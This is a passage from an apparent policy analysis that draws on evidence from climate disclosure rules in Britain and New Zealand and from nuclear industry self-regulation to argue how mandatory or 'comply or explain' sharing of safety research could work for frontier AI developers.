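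Companies also started early once they knew a rule was coming. *Understanding climate-related disclosures of UK financial institutions* finds that firms that had disclosed less caught up with the others, and links this to official guidance about future mandatory reporting. Gehricke and colleagues surveyed 31 early reporters in New Zealand, and 15 said they wanted to avoid the rush and expense of starting late. If governments announced a date when sharing research would become mandatory, AI developers might begin to build systems for exchanging it before that date.

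Fear of lawsuits can make reports vaguer. Gehricke and colleagues cite research by Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2025), which suggests that the information firms give becomes less verifiable and less meaningful after other companies in their industry are sued over environmental disclosures. This supports the argument that AI developers will write less once courts can use their words against them. The evidence covers voluntary statements as well as required ones, so it partly supports specifying exactly what a report must contain.

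### Whether climate reporting changed conduct

Companies can report more fully without changing what they do. The best evidence that reporting can change conduct comes from an older and narrower British rule, which has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. The companies it covered cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European firms. By another estimate, British companies that had already disclosed voluntarily cut theirs by nearly 12%. Compulsory reporting can therefore affect even companies that already disclosed their emissions, perhaps because it makes them easier for investors to compare.

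The early evidence from New Zealand is mixed. After the law passed in 2021, the carbon intensity (emissions relative to revenue) of the investments held by fund managers under the law rose relative to that of other managers. Once reporting began, they moved towards investments with lower carbon intensity compared with other managers, but a measure of their exposure to environmental and social risks got worse.

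In 2026, Britain's FCA proposed replacing "comply or explain" with mandatory climate disclosure for most items, according to Mondaq's *FCA consults on sustainability disclosures for listed companies*. The main exception would be Scope 3 emissions, and companies would get an extra year before reporting on them.

"Comply or explain" could be a useful first step for AI. Each developer would release its main risk-mitigation findings from the past year or give a reason for withholding them, such as danger to the public or commercial value. This would go further than question 24 of the HAIP reporting framework, which a company can answer with a list of conferences. A developer could still leave out a finding, but an employee or auditor who knew of it could show that the developer's statement was false.

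### How AI differs from these industries

| Industry | Organizations covered | Main reason for secrecy | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Thousands of sponsors | Disappointing results hurt sales | Whether a registered trial has results |
| Conflict minerals | About 1,000 filers | Suppliers and smugglers hide origins | Whether a company filed, but rarely the origin |
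| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 members in the 1990s | Bad publicity | Reported emissions |
| Climate reporting | About 200 in New Zealand | Cost and commercial sensitivity | Emissions, with some uncertainty |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps a dozen developers | Rivals can copy methods, and attackers can misuse some | Whether a document exists |

The small number of AI developers makes enforcement easier. The FDA has to watch thousands of sponsors, many of them small, whereas an AI regulator could assign a team to every leading company. Sanctions could therefore be much more likely than they have been for late trial results. But with so few companies, researchers will find it harder to measure a law's effect.

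AI also changes much faster. New Zealand passed its law in October 2021, but the first compulsory reports were not due until 2024, and people agreed on what the American trial law covered only after ten years and a second rule. A statute that named particular AI safety tests would probably be out of date after a delay that long, so the duty would have to be general, such as reporting the tests a developer used.

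The American nuclear power industry is closer to AI in size. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from equipment failures and near misses. King and Lenox cite a study in which Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. A federal regulator backed the institute. Twice, the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

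Leading AI developers share some of the power plant operators' incentives, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But the operators faced less competition because government regulated their markets. An operator could tell another plant how a valve had failed and lose few customers, whereas an AI developer that explains its best safeguard may help a rival win the next contract.
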